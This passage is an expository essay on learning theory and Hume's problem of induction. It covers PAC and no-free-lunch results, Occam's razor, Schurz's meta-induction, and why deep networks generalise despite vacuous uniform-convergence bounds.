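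Agnostic learning needs about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, and squaring ε makes this number much larger. For a finite class, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the bound 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². For conjunctions of twenty attributes, this comes to 21,817 berries, compared with 532 when a perfect rule exists. The learner needs more berries because it can no longer eliminate a rule after one mistake. Every rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to tell an error rate of, say, 15 percent from one of 20 percent.

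The error of a learned rule thus has two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best rule in H, and the *estimation error* is the amount by which the learned rule's error exceeds it. A richer class tends to reduce approximation error and increase estimation error. The theorem controls only estimation error, so if even the best rule in the forager's class is bad, the theorem guarantees only that the learned rule will do nearly as well as that one. Uniform convergence helps somewhat, because the forager will then probably see a high training error and can tell that the class was a poor choice.

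### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that the forager cannot avoid choosing a class by allowing every possible rule. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, for any learner and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible descriptions, there are a distribution D and a target rule that is perfect under D, such that with probability at least 1/7 the learner's true error is at least 1/8.

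1. Choose 2m kinds of berry and let D make them equally common. A sample of m berries contains at most m kinds, so at least half the kinds are missing from it.
2. Consider all 2^(2m) ways of labelling the kinds. For any kind missing from the sample, the labellings come in pairs that differ only on that kind. The learner sees the same sample under both members of a pair and makes the same prediction, so it is right under one and wrong under the other.
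3. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong about half of the missing kinds, which make up at least half of the berries. Its average error is at least 1/4.
4. At least one labelling is as bad as the average. Take it as the target.
5. An error can't exceed 1. If the learner's error reached 1/8 with probability less than 1/7, its expected error would be less than 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8), which is 1/4. So the probability is at least 1/7.

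With twenty attributes there are 1,048,576 descriptions, so a learner that considers every rule can fail in this way even after half a million examples. An extension of the theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set as an exercise, implies that after 532 examples such a learner's expected error is at least 49.97 percent for some target, hardly better than tossing a coin. But 532 examples are enough if the target is a conjunction and the learner considers only conjunctions.

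A target on which one learner fails can still be learned by another that happens to start with a small class containing it. The proof needs only a set of 2m kinds that the class can label in every way. A class of infinite VC dimension has such a set for every m, so the proof also shows that such a class cannot be learned.

### Wolpert's average over all worlds

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert published theorems with a more alarming interpretation, that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a person who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 methods of making the predictions. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error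 in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. If the histories are equally likely, every method has an expected error of one half, so counterinduction does as well as induction.

Wolpert proved a similar result for learning rules from examples, counting errors only on descriptions missing from the sample. He concluded that cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods by testing them on held-out data, has no more formal justification than choosing the method that does worst on those data. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz called the theorems "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". Hume's argument left people with their inductive habits but no argument for them, and on this reading the theorems go further by implying that no habit is better than its opposite.

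The conclusion depends on giving every possible world the same weight, which makes the label of each unseen description as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. A forager who had found a million kinds of soft berry edible would still have to give even odds on the next soft kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this weighting amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, which is why all methods then do equally badly.

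Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it, and that as many weightings favour one method as favour its rival. Some critics tried to justify one by pointing to strong regularities in the actual world, but the evidence for those regularities is inductive, which brings back Hume's problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead ask Wolpert to justify the equal weighting, and they doubt that there is any objective probability distribution over possible worlds for it to describe. Counting weightings doesn't justify it either, because the count gives each weighting equal weight. Their reply defeats the claim that all methods are equivalent, but a Humean skeptic needs only the possibility that a given method fails.

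Even without the averaging, for every learner that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this result and compare it to the part of Hume's argument that rules out a demonstration that induction will succeed.

### A justification relative to the class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald then question whether standard methods take only data as input. ERM needs both examples and a class of rules, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it only once the class is specified. Since nobody claims that ERM works with every class in every world, it is fairer to judge it relative to the class it is given.

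For a finite class and n examples, the expected error of ERM exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|H|/(2n)), whatever D is. By the same calculation, a method that picks the rule with the most training mistakes has an expected error at most that far below the worst rule's. On the hillside where red or soft berries are edible, the worst conjunction is "not red and not soft", which is wrong about every berry. With 10,000 examples, ERM has an expected error of at most 18.3 percent, while the method that picks the most mistaken rule has an expected error of at least 96.7 percent. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. If a forager trains a thousand candidate methods on half of the 10,000 examples and uses the other half to choose between them, the expected error is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best candidate trained on the first half.

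These guarantees hold for every D, so they also hold on average over Wolpert's equally weighted worlds. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because in nearly all of those worlds every rule in the class is wrong about half the time. The best and worst rules are then almost equally bad, so it hardly matters which one a method approaches. Counting errors only on unseen descriptions doesn't explain the consistency, since with forty yes-or-no attributes, equally common descriptions and fewer than a million examples, the result differs from counting errors on all descriptions by at most about one part in a million.

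One objection is that ERM is biased whatever the class, because it relies on past success as a guide to future success. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this bias comes from the learning problem, which assumes independent draws from a single distribution, and that the bias is provably a good one under this assumption. They also concede that method and class can't always be cleanly separated. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives each berry the label of the most similar berries in the sample, has no obvious class, and in very large neural networks the training procedure and the class interact in complicated ways.

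The reply leaves open where the class comes from. Suppose a second forager uses *parity rules*, which call a berry edible if it has an odd number of the attributes on some list. There are 2^20 such rules over twenty attributes, fewer than there are conjunctions, so by the finite-class bound this forager needs 370 examples instead of 532. No botanist would expect edibility to work like that, but the theorem gives no reason to reject parity rules. Preferring conjunctions takes knowledge of plants, which people acquired by induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking what justifies that knowledge leads back to the regress of inductive assumptions, which soon goes beyond machine learning. They conclude that justifying a learned rule outright is exactly as hard as Hume's original problem.

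### Does the theory favour simplicity?

One traditional way to choose the class is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. In 1987 Blumer and colleagues argued that learning theory supports it. Few rules have short descriptions, so a learner that considers only those rules uses a small class and gets a good guarantee. But the guarantee depends only on how small the class is. Judea Pearl had noted in 1978 that any other set with the same number of rules would have done as well, and Daniel Herrmann later proved a parallel result for an "Anti-Occam" learner that uses a small class of complicated rules. Description length also depends on the language, and any rule has a short description in a language with a short name for it.

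Sterkenburg therefore applies the razor to classes instead of individual rules, and measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension. He argues that anyone who wants a learning guarantee needs a class of finite dimension, and that a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. So a learner should express its prior knowledge in as simple a class as that knowledge allows. Without that last condition, the best class would contain a single rule and have dimension 0, and there would be nothing to learn.

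The argument is valid, but it supports less than the name "Occam's razor" suggests. Parity rules over twenty attributes have VC dimension 20 and conjunctions have at least that, so by this measure the parity class is no more complex than the class of conjunctions. A class that contains only one absurd rule with twenty conditions is simpler than either. Excluding rules before seeing the data strengthens the guarantee, and prior knowledge has to determine which rules to exclude. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, whose work the next section discusses, prefer to call VC dimension an alternative to simplicity.

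Often the forager doesn't know enough to settle on one small class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed *structural risk minimization* for this situation, and Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, extends the argument to it. The learner lists a sequence of classes in advance, usually each containing the one before, and gives them weights that add up to at most 1. It then picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. For a class of dimension d and weight w, the penalty is proportional to √((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/m), so a rule from a richer class has to fit the data better to be picked.

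John Norton, a philosopher of science, objects that such a preference works only when the ordering of the classes matches the facts, so that "simplicity" merely stands in for background knowledge. Sterkenburg answers that the method is a good bet even for someone with no opinion about whether the truth is simple, because the learner can gain a lot and lose very little. His example has a hundred nested classes with dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights, and δ at 0.05. If the best rule is already in the class of dimension 25, the error term in the guarantee is 56 percent of what ERM would have on the largest class. If the best rule appears only in the last class, the term is about 2 percent larger than ERM's. If the method chooses a rule that fits badly, or one from far along the sequence, this is a sign that the sequence was a poor choice and the learner should start again.

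This answers the charge of circularity, because the bet is reasonable before anyone knows whether the ordering is right. It is less clear that simplicity is what makes the bet reasonable. A learner can put every rule in a class of its own and give the rules unequal weights. Each class then has dimension 0, yet the bet has the same form, with large gains if a favoured rule is good and small losses otherwise. Sterkenburg regards this as a special case and holds that capacity still plays a role in the usual nested version. But it suggests that the benefit comes from ranking the possibilities in advance, and that simplicity is one of many ways to rank them. He also grants that no theorem shows a learner must trade fit for simplicity to get these guarantees. He proves only that ERM on the whole collection cannot meet a closely related standard when the collection has infinite dimension.

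Structural risk minimization also provides only part of Valiant's guarantee. The number of examples needed now depends on which rule the learner is competing with, so the forager can't calculate it in advance.

### Limits of the characterization

A still weaker promise, called *consistency*, lets the number of examples depend on D as well. It is nearly as weak as Reichenbach's standard. When the possible descriptions can be put in a numbered list, a learner that memorises the sample and answers "inedible" to everything else is consistent, because with enough examples the descriptions it has not seen have very little total probability under D.

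*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives a more informative standard between these extremes. PAC bounds describe the worst distribution at each sample size n, and the worst distribution can change as n grows. In practice, a learner faces a single distribution, and its error may fall much faster. The paper therefore studies how quickly error falls for each fixed distribution D, with constants that may depend on D. When some rule in the class is perfect, the best achievable rate for the class must be exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

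VC dimension doesn't determine where a class falls in this classification. Suppose berries come in separate families of one, two, three and more kinds, and each rule accepts some of the kinds in a single family and nothing else. The class shatters every family, so its VC dimension is infinite and it isn't PAC learnable. But once the forager sees an edible berry, the family is known and only finitely many rules remain, so for any fixed D the error falls exponentially, though the forager can't say beforehand when the fall will begin. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a corresponding classification for ERM, with four possible rates instead of three. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the general theory to cases where the class may not contain a perfect rule.

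Other learning problems may have no counterpart to VC dimension. Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied one in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), which they later published as *Learnability Can Be Undecidable*. Suppose diameters are exact real numbers between 0 and 1, and D is concentrated on a finite or infinite list of them. After seeing a sample, the learner has to name a finite set of diameters that captures nearly all the probability. Whether any learner can always do this depends on how large the infinity of the real numbers is, which the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) leave open. So no finite combinatorial measure like VC dimension can characterise this kind of learning.

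The result doesn't affect the theorem about yes-or-no rules, and it relies on treating learners as arbitrary mathematical functions. Sterkenburg's *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) discusses a framework in which learners have to be computer programs and this type of independence from ZFC does not arise.

Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, distinguishes a statement that the axioms can't settle from a question that no computer program can answer in every case. The second kind of problem arises in learning yes-or-no rules. According to *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021), no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary class of rules is learnable, much as none can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. Someone setting up a learning task can usually avoid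 this difficulty by choosing a class whose VC dimension is already known, such as half-planes.

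## Two philosophical proposals built on learning theory, and their critics

The theorems so far depend on a class of rules and a distribution, and a skeptic can ask what justifies either. Some philosophers still think learning theory at least partly answers Hume. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni based their case on VC theory in their 2007 book, *Reliable Reasoning*. Gerhard Schurz based his on a branch of learning theory that needs no distribution.

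### Reliability as the test of a method

Harman, a philosopher, and Kulkarni, an engineer, summarised their book and answered its critics in a 2009 symposium in the journal Abstracta (*Special Issue III*). They think the usual comparison of induction with deduction is misleading. Logic covers what follows from what, but not what we should believe. Someone who notices that their beliefs imply an absurd conclusion may do better to give up one of the beliefs than to accept the conclusion.

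Harman and Kulkarni propose to judge a method of inference by how likely its conclusions are to be correct. On a popular alternative view, we justify a method by adjusting our methods and opinions to each other until they fit, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. Harman and Kulkarni accept that people reason this way, and give jurors as an example, but they cite evidence that the results are fragile and unreliable.

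The VC theorem answers that question for empirical risk minimization, which Harman and Kulkarni call enumerative induction, whenever the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension. They offer this as a response to one traditional form of Hume's problem, which asks what can be shown about induction *a priori*.

VC dimension resembles a measure proposed by Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. Popper measured the simplicity of a class of hypotheses by how much data it would take to falsify the claim that the class contains the correct one. Shattering also concerns falsification, because if a class shatters a set of berries, no labelling of those berries could show that the class lacks a perfect rule. But Harman and Kulkarni point out that the two measures differ and that VC dimension is more important.

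The sine family from the previous section shows why. Suppose that berries of 1, 2 and 4 millimetres are edible and a berry of 3 millimetres is not. No rule of the form "edible if and only if sin(αx) is positive" fits these four berries. To fit the berries of 1 and 2 millimetres, α must be between 0 and 90 degrees (ignoring full turns). To fit the 3-millimetre berry, α must also be at least 60 degrees, but then sin(4α) is negative. So four berries can refute the family, although it shatters other sets of every size. Learning requires that every sufficiently large set of berries have a labelling that would refute the class, not just that some set does.

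### Objections in the symposium

Glenn Shafer, who works on the foundations of probability, objected to the assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. This objection is older than Hume's *Treatise*. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz that if the younger of two people outlives the older in 1,000 recorded pairs and dies first in 500, we may safely conclude that the younger is twice as likely to outlive the older as to die first. Leibniz replied that new diseases appear, and that recording deaths, however many, does not limit how nature may vary in future. Shafer added that the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail tests of *exchangeability*, the condition that the order of the examples makes no difference to their probability, so researchers routinely shuffle the data first.

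Harman and Kulkarni answered that the assumption is close enough to the truth in some useful cases, such as teaching a machine to read handwritten postal codes, and that the theory can tolerate slow change. Shafer noted that a method can survive a change in the mix of cases if the relation between features and labels is stable. For example, suppose a rule is wrong about 5 percent of berries on the hillside. Suppose also that, compared with the hillside, each description has the same label in the next valley and no kind of berry is more than three times as common there. The rule is then wrong about at most 15 percent of the valley's berries. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually, but only if the forager is right about the labels and the mix in the valley, and the evidence for both is inductive.

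Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued that people want more than reliability from induction. They also want to understand why things happen and to reach conclusions worth having. Thagard could confirm that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, for example, which would be reliable but pointless. Scientists inferred the existence of genes and viruses by looking for the best explanation of what they observed, though the same kind of reasoning led them to phlogiston. The psychologist Stephen Hanson described a case of prediction without much understanding. He and a colleague used a learning method to tell from brain scans whether people were looking at faces or houses, with 92 percent accuracy on new cases. But they could not use the method to identify which parts of the scan mattered without making strong assumptions that Hanson thought were probably false.

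Harman and Kulkarni replied that experts can label things nobody observes directly, such as a person's mental state. This answers Thagard's worry that the theory would restrict psychology to behaviour, but it doesn't explain how anyone could have discovered viruses before there were experts to label them. Harman and Kulkarni conceded the larger point, saying they had never meant statistical learning theory to be a complete account of inductive reasoning.

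The philosopher Michael Strevens asked what learning theory justifies anyone in believing. A traveller boarding an aircraft wants good reason to believe the aerodynamics behind its design. On Strevens's reading, a learning theorist can say only that the aerodynamic theory came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth. The method may not even be designed to find the truth. If berries with the same description are sometimes edible and sometimes not, the best yes-or-no rule is a useful simplification that everyone knows to be false.

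Harman and Kulkarni replied that their theory is about the next cases rather than the infinite limit. They are right, and Strevens's "eventually" describes Putnam's and Gold's learners better than Valiant's. Harman and Kulkarni also said that the sample and a new berry's features together are evidence for the label the learned rule gives that berry. The theorem does not establish this, because 1 − δ does not measure confidence in the one rule a forager has learned, let alone in the label that rule gives a particular berry.

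Strevens also doubted that VC dimension captures what scientists mean by simplicity. Newton's theory of gravity is a standard example of a simple explanation, yet it can accommodate a great deal of data because astronomers can always suppose there are unseen bodies. They explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by supposing there was another planet, and found Neptune. They explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they called Vulcan does not exist. This example doesn't damage Harman and Kulkarni's main argument, since they treat VC dimension as an alternative to simplicity.

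### Knowing whether the theorem applies

Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, asked whether we can tell that a class has finite VC dimension. No algorithm can do this for every class definable by an arithmetic formula with addition and multiplication, a result similar to the one at the end of the previous section. Zhao proved this by constructing, from any computer program, a class whose VC dimension is finite exactly when the program halts on only finitely many inputs. An algorithm that could recognise classes of finite VC dimension could therefore recognise such programs, which is impossible. Even Putnam's trial-and-error procedures, which may change their answer a finite number of times, can't correctly identify which of these classes have finite VC dimension.

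Zhao concludes that the problem of induction reappears at a deeper level. The question of when a method is reliable has become the question of when a condition holds, and we have no general way to answer it.

The theorem is correct, but it matters little to the forager. Zhao concedes that once we fix a particular class, we can usually tell whether its dimension is finite. The forager can also choose one of the many classes already known to have finite VC dimension. These include any class that a single formula defines over the real numbers using addition, multiplication and exponentiation, such as half-planes, circles and polynomial curves of any fixed degree.

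The VC dimension of a class is also a mathematical fact about the forager's own rules, and it doesn't depend on how nature behaves. Someone who doesn't know it is missing some mathematics, which is different from not knowing whether the next valley resembles this one. Applying the VC theorem does raise Hume's problem again, but through the assumption about the distribution, as Goodman's riddle shows.

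### Emeralds with dates

Suppose each example is the date on which someone examines an emerald, labelled with the emerald's colour, and H contains two rules, "always green" and "green until t, then blue". By the finite-class bound, 106 emeralds are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. Allowing every possible date of change makes the class infinite but only slightly harder to learn, because the rules are then thresholds in time, and the class of such thresholds has VC dimension 1.

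If D includes dates after t, a large enough sample is very likely to yield an accurate rule. When late emeralds make up more than 5 percent of the draws, a sample of 106 has less than a 0.5 percent chance of containing none. When they make up 5 percent or less, either rule is accurate enough.

A collector who lives before t, however, can only sample emeralds examined before t. If D covers only those dates, both rules have a true error of zero, so the guarantee holds whichever one the learner outputs. But if t is midnight tonight, one rule predicts that tomorrow's emerald will be green and the other that it will be blue. A larger sample or a smaller ε doesn't help, because the true error gives tomorrow no weight. The calculation about the next valley doesn't help either. It limited the error by assuming that no kind of berry was more than three times as common there, but tomorrow's emeralds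 have probability zero under D, so no such multiple exists for them.

The collector could get rid of the second rule by leaving the date out of the examples. Every emerald would then have the same description, and the only possible rules would be "green" and "blue". But using "green" tomorrow would still require assuming that tomorrow's emeralds come from the same distribution as the examples. VC dimension doesn't help in choosing between the original rules, because a class containing only "always green" and a class containing only "green until t, then blue" both have dimension 0.

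### Prediction without a distribution

Schurz's proposal uses a part of learning theory called *prediction with expert advice*, which makes no assumption about how events are generated. In each of T rounds, the learner sees the predictions of N predictors, makes its own prediction, and then observes the event. The predictors might be field guides, statistical rules, horoscopes or people who claim to see the future. The learner needs to know only what they predict and how accurate they have been so far. The learner's *regret* is its total error minus that of the predictor with the lowest total error after all T rounds.

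Suppose the forager picks 10,000 berries one at a time and consults sixteen advisers about each. Copying whichever adviser has the best record so far can work badly, because the berries could come in an order that makes each leader fail just as the forager starts to copy it.

For any fixed policy of answering "edible" or "inedible", some sequence of berries makes the forager wrong all 10,000 times. Suppose one adviser always says "edible" and another always says "inedible". One of them is right at least half the time, so the forager's regret is at least 5,000. The forager can avoid this by *hedging*, which means stating a probability or tossing a weighted coin, as long as the berries can't depend on how the coin lands.

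In the standard method, the forager gives each adviser a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the number of mistakes the adviser has made and η is a positive number called the *learning rate*. The forager then says "edible" with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by advisers who say "edible". If η is chosen well, the expected regret is at most

√((T/2) ln N)

for every possible sequence of events. The proof keeps track of the total weight.

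1. The total weight starts at N. At the end it is at least the weight of the best adviser, which is e^(−ηB) if that adviser made B mistakes.
2. In each round, let p be the forager's probability of being wrong. This is also the share of the weight held by advisers who are wrong. When they lose weight, the total is multiplied by 1 − p + pe^(−η), which is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) by an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding.
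3. After T rounds, the total weight is therefore at most N·e^(−ηF + η²T/8), where F is the forager's expected number of mistakes.
4. So e^(−ηB) is at most N·e^(−ηF + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that F − B is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8.
5. This is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound.

With 10,000 berries and sixteen advisers, T/2 is 5,000 and ln N is about 2.77, so the square root of their product is about 118. The forager expects at most 118 more mistakes than the best adviser, or 1.2 percent of the rounds. The learning rate is about 0.047, so an adviser loses 4.6 percent of its weight with each mistake. Consulting a million advisers would raise the bound only to 263. With sixteen advisers but only a hundred berries, the bound is about 12 mistakes, or 12 percent of the rounds.

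No step of the proof mentions a distribution or assumes that the future resembles the past. But it promises only that the forager will do nearly as well as the best available adviser. If the best adviser makes 500 mistakes, the forager expects at most 618. If the best adviser makes 4,900, the limit is 5,018, which is no better than tossing a fair coin. (A conjecture about heuristic estimators, discussed later, also measures success against a reference method.)

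### From the best predictor to induction

*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz 2024) summarises an argument that Schurz has been developing since at least 2004. He distinguishes *object-induction*, ordinary induction about things such as berries and emeralds, from *meta-induction*, induction about how well different methods predict.

1. Meta-induction will do nearly as well as the best accessible method, whatever happens. This is a theorem, and its proof doesn't rely on induction. Schurz's version has a slightly larger bound, about 2.9 percent of the rounds in the forager's case.
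2. Object-inductive methods have so far predicted better than the accessible alternatives. This is a report about the past.
3. So meta-induction now favours object-inductive methods, and we are justified in relying on them.

The argument improves on Reichenbach's, which could not rule out a clairvoyant who predicts better than any inductive rule. Schurz doesn't need to rule one out, because a meta-inductivist would come to follow any clairvoyant who did predict better. Schurz claims only that meta-induction is optimal, not that it is reliable. In a chaotic world every method might fail, including meta-induction, even though it would still be among the best available.

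Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, accepts the theorem but qualifies the conclusion. He notes that giving a method the most weight does not guarantee following it, because many weaker rivals can together outweigh it. Suppose science is one of the forager's sixteen advisers and has made 50 fewer mistakes than each of the others. It then has only 41 percent of the total weight, so if the others all disagree with it, the forager will probably side with them. If it has made 200 fewer mistakes, it has 99.9 percent. Schurz's argument therefore requires science to have been much more successful than its rivals, which Sterkenburg thinks may be too strong an assumption.

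Sterkenburg also argues that Schurz can justify following induction only *for now*. If science lost its lead, the meta-inductivist would abandon it, so the argument doesn't support induction as a permanent policy. Schurz replies that evidence always supports a theory only until contrary evidence arrives. This seems a fair answer, but the bound may not justify even following induction for now, because it limits only the total number of mistakes over many rounds. Suppose science has made 200 fewer mistakes than each rival, and from tomorrow it is always wrong while one rival is always right. The meta-inductivist will be wrong in nearly all of the next hundred rounds without breaking the bound, because the rival's old mistakes still count against it.

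Schurz has tried to extend the argument from single predictions to general claims. He proposes running many prediction games, some about the distant future and some with the events in a different order. Methods can also "predict" past events such as ice ages, provided nobody used those events to design the methods. If the probabilities that meta-induction recommends stay roughly the same however the events are reordered, someone who has to act on them is justified in believing that the order doesn't matter. That belief is the exchangeability assumption that Shafer questioned. Schurz grants that his method can't justify laws meant to hold forever.

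All these games can score methods only on past events. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, describes methods that have agreed with object-induction in every round so far but will depart from it later. Meta-induction gives these methods the same weight as object-induction because their records are identical. Bakshi concludes that Schurz can't justify object-induction even for now. Schurz would exclude such methods from the pool because they are algorithmically more complex, but Bakshi answers that this relies on the inductive assumption that simpler methods will predict better.

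How much this matters in the next round depends on which methods are in the pool. In Bakshi's list, one method departs from induction tomorrow, another the day after, and so on. If the pool contains ordinary induction and fifteen of these, only one-sixteenth of the weight is on blue emeralds tomorrow. But if all fifteen switch to blue tomorrow and differ from one another only later, fifteen-sixteenths of the weight is on blue. The regret bound holds for both pools, and nothing in the records favors either one. The collector of dated emeralds had the same difficulty choosing D.

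The theorem also assumes a fixed list of methods, while people keep inventing new ones. In a 2019 follow-up paper, Sterkenburg argued that Schurz needs a form of optimality that covers a growing pool of methods, and Schurz says he has extended his results to such pools. In *Crossing Levels* (2023), Henderson argues that the justification for meta-induction does not carry over to object-induction.

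### Whether this answers Hume

Philosophers disagree about how much of Hume's problem learning theory solves. Schurz called his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*. Sterkenburg had reservations about Schurz's argument but judged that it "comes remarkably close" to an actual justification of induction. Harman and Kulkarni claim only that learning theory provides one kind of response.

Colin Howson thought that Hume was right and that no such argument could show otherwise. In *Hume's Problem* (2000), he argued that a sound inductive inference needs, in addition to the data, at least one *inductive assumption* that gives some of the possibilities consistent with the data more weight than others. Given such an assumption, the inference can be sound, but logic can't justify the assumption. In *No answer to Hume* (2011), he argued that formal learning theory cannot, even in principle, answer Hume.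 In *Hume's theorem* (2013), he argued that the mathematics of probability itself supports Hume and that appealing to exchangeability doesn't help.

Howson's account fits PAC learning well. The forager's conclusion follows from the sample only if we also assume that some conjunction is correct and that future berries come from the same distribution. Meta-induction is consistent with his account too, because although its theorem contains no inductive assumption, it also implies nothing about the next berry. To get a prediction, the forager has to choose a pool of advisers, and Bakshi's methods show that this choice can determine the answer. Neither proposal therefore refutes Howson's position, though the theorems still establish when a given method succeeds.

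In *The Problem of Induction*, a draft chapter from 2021, John Norton argues that Hume's problem arises only if induction has universal rules that need justifying, and that there are no such rules. He thinks local facts justify each inductive inference instead. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. According to Norton, a principle about crystals justified her inference, not a general rule about samples.

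Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn have suggested that Norton's theory could help identify which methods count as inductive in a given field. Bakshi objects that the two approaches give different verdicts. Norton's theory justifies Curie's inference straight away from facts about crystals, while meta-induction justifies it only after the method has built up a good record.

On Norton's view, a forager should prefer conjunctions to parity rules because facts about plants favour conjunctions. Those facts need support too, and critics have argued that this leads to a regress or a circle as bad as Hume's. Norton replies that tracing the support for a scientific claim leads through a dense network of other claims, not towards ever more general principles. He accepts that the network contains circles, but considers them harmless unless they produce contradictions or leave something undetermined.

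This is a plausible description of how scientists support particular claims, but it is less convincing as a reply to someone who doubts all claims about the future at once. Such a skeptic can accept every past observation and still ask why any regularity in the network should continue, and Norton can answer only by citing other regularities in the network. He thinks a mature science needs no further justification, whereas Howson would say the whole network still rests on an inductive assumption.

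## Deep networks: learning that the standard guarantee does not explain

Many modern neural networks have far more adjustable numbers, called *weights*, than training examples, yet they often do well on new cases. A network computes its output by alternately multiplying by its weights and applying a simple nonlinear function. Each setting of the weights is one rule, and the hypothesis class contains the rules for every setting. The bounds so far get weaker as the class gets richer, so judging by them, these networks should learn badly.

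### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation, that training never uses most of this flexibility, conflicts with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training. The researchers trained standard networks on the real labels, then again after replacing every label with a random one. They expected training to stall or slow down greatly on the random labels, which have no relationship to the images, but it took only a small constant factor longer to fit them.

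| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing gets 10 percent right. A larger network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Techniques that discourage complicated rules, such as penalising large weights, raised the first network's test accuracy on real labels to 89.05 percent. But that network did fairly well without these techniques, and most of the networks could still fit random labels when the techniques were used.

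The experiment shows why a bound for the whole class fails here. Such a bound depends only on the class and the number of examples, so it is the same for both sets of labels. On random labels the network has no training error and a true error of 90 percent, so the bound on the gap between them must be at least about 90 points. For the real labels, the bound therefore guarantees only that the network does about as well as guessing, although the network is wrong about 14 percent of the time. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is true but guarantees no more than guessing would achieve.

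The finite-class bound is even weaker. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the first network's class contains 2^52,780,864 rules. For 50,000 photographs, √(ln|H|/(2m)) is about 19, so the bound on the true error is about 1,900 percent. Lowering it to 5 percent would take about 7.3 billion photographs.

### Removing the rules that training never picks

Training on real photographs would never pick most of the rules in this class, so perhaps the theorist should leave them out. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, left out as many as possible by fixing both the learner and D and keeping only the rules that the learner outputs on ordinary samples from D. They proved that in some cases every remaining rule is nearly perfect, but the uniform convergence bound is still close to 100 percent.

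In the simplest case, each input has a short part that indicates the label and a very long part that is random noise. The learner takes one training step, which adds the training inputs with positive labels and subtracts those with negative labels. The rule it learns therefore contains a copy of each training example's noise. To classify an input, the rule computes a score that is positive when the answer is right.

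1. The short part of any input contributes 4 to the score.
2. A training example's noise matches the copy in the rule, which adds about 32. The rule gets every training example right.
3. A fresh example's noise matches nothing in the rule. If the noise has a thousand times as many components as there are training examples, it typically moves the score up or down by about 1. The rule is then wrong about 4 times in 100,000.
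4. Now reverse the sign of all the noise in the training sample. Each score becomes about 4 − 32, or −28, so the rule gets every example in the reversed sample wrong.
5. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may ignore a small fraction δ of samples, but this isn't enough to remove one sample from every such pair.

The bound therefore has to cover a nearly perfect rule together with a sample that it gets entirely wrong. But a learner like the forager only needs its training error to be informative about the rule it learned from its own sample, regardless of how that rule would have scored on another.

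Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different sizes. Its test error fell as the training set grew. Yet when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network got all the moved points wrong. They also checked published bounds based on the sizes of a network's weights. For a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits, ten times as much data cut the test error by about 63 percent but made the bounds almost five times as large.

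*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a simpler problem caused by noisy labels. Suppose even the best possible rule misclassifies 10 percent of berries. A rule that fits the sample perfectly then has zero training error but a true error of at least 10 percent, so no bound on the gap between the two can shrink to zero as the sample grows.

None of this contradicts the VC theorem, which concerns success under every D. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for such success and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still explain generalization in networks trained with explicit penalties on complexity.

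### Charging for one rule instead of the class

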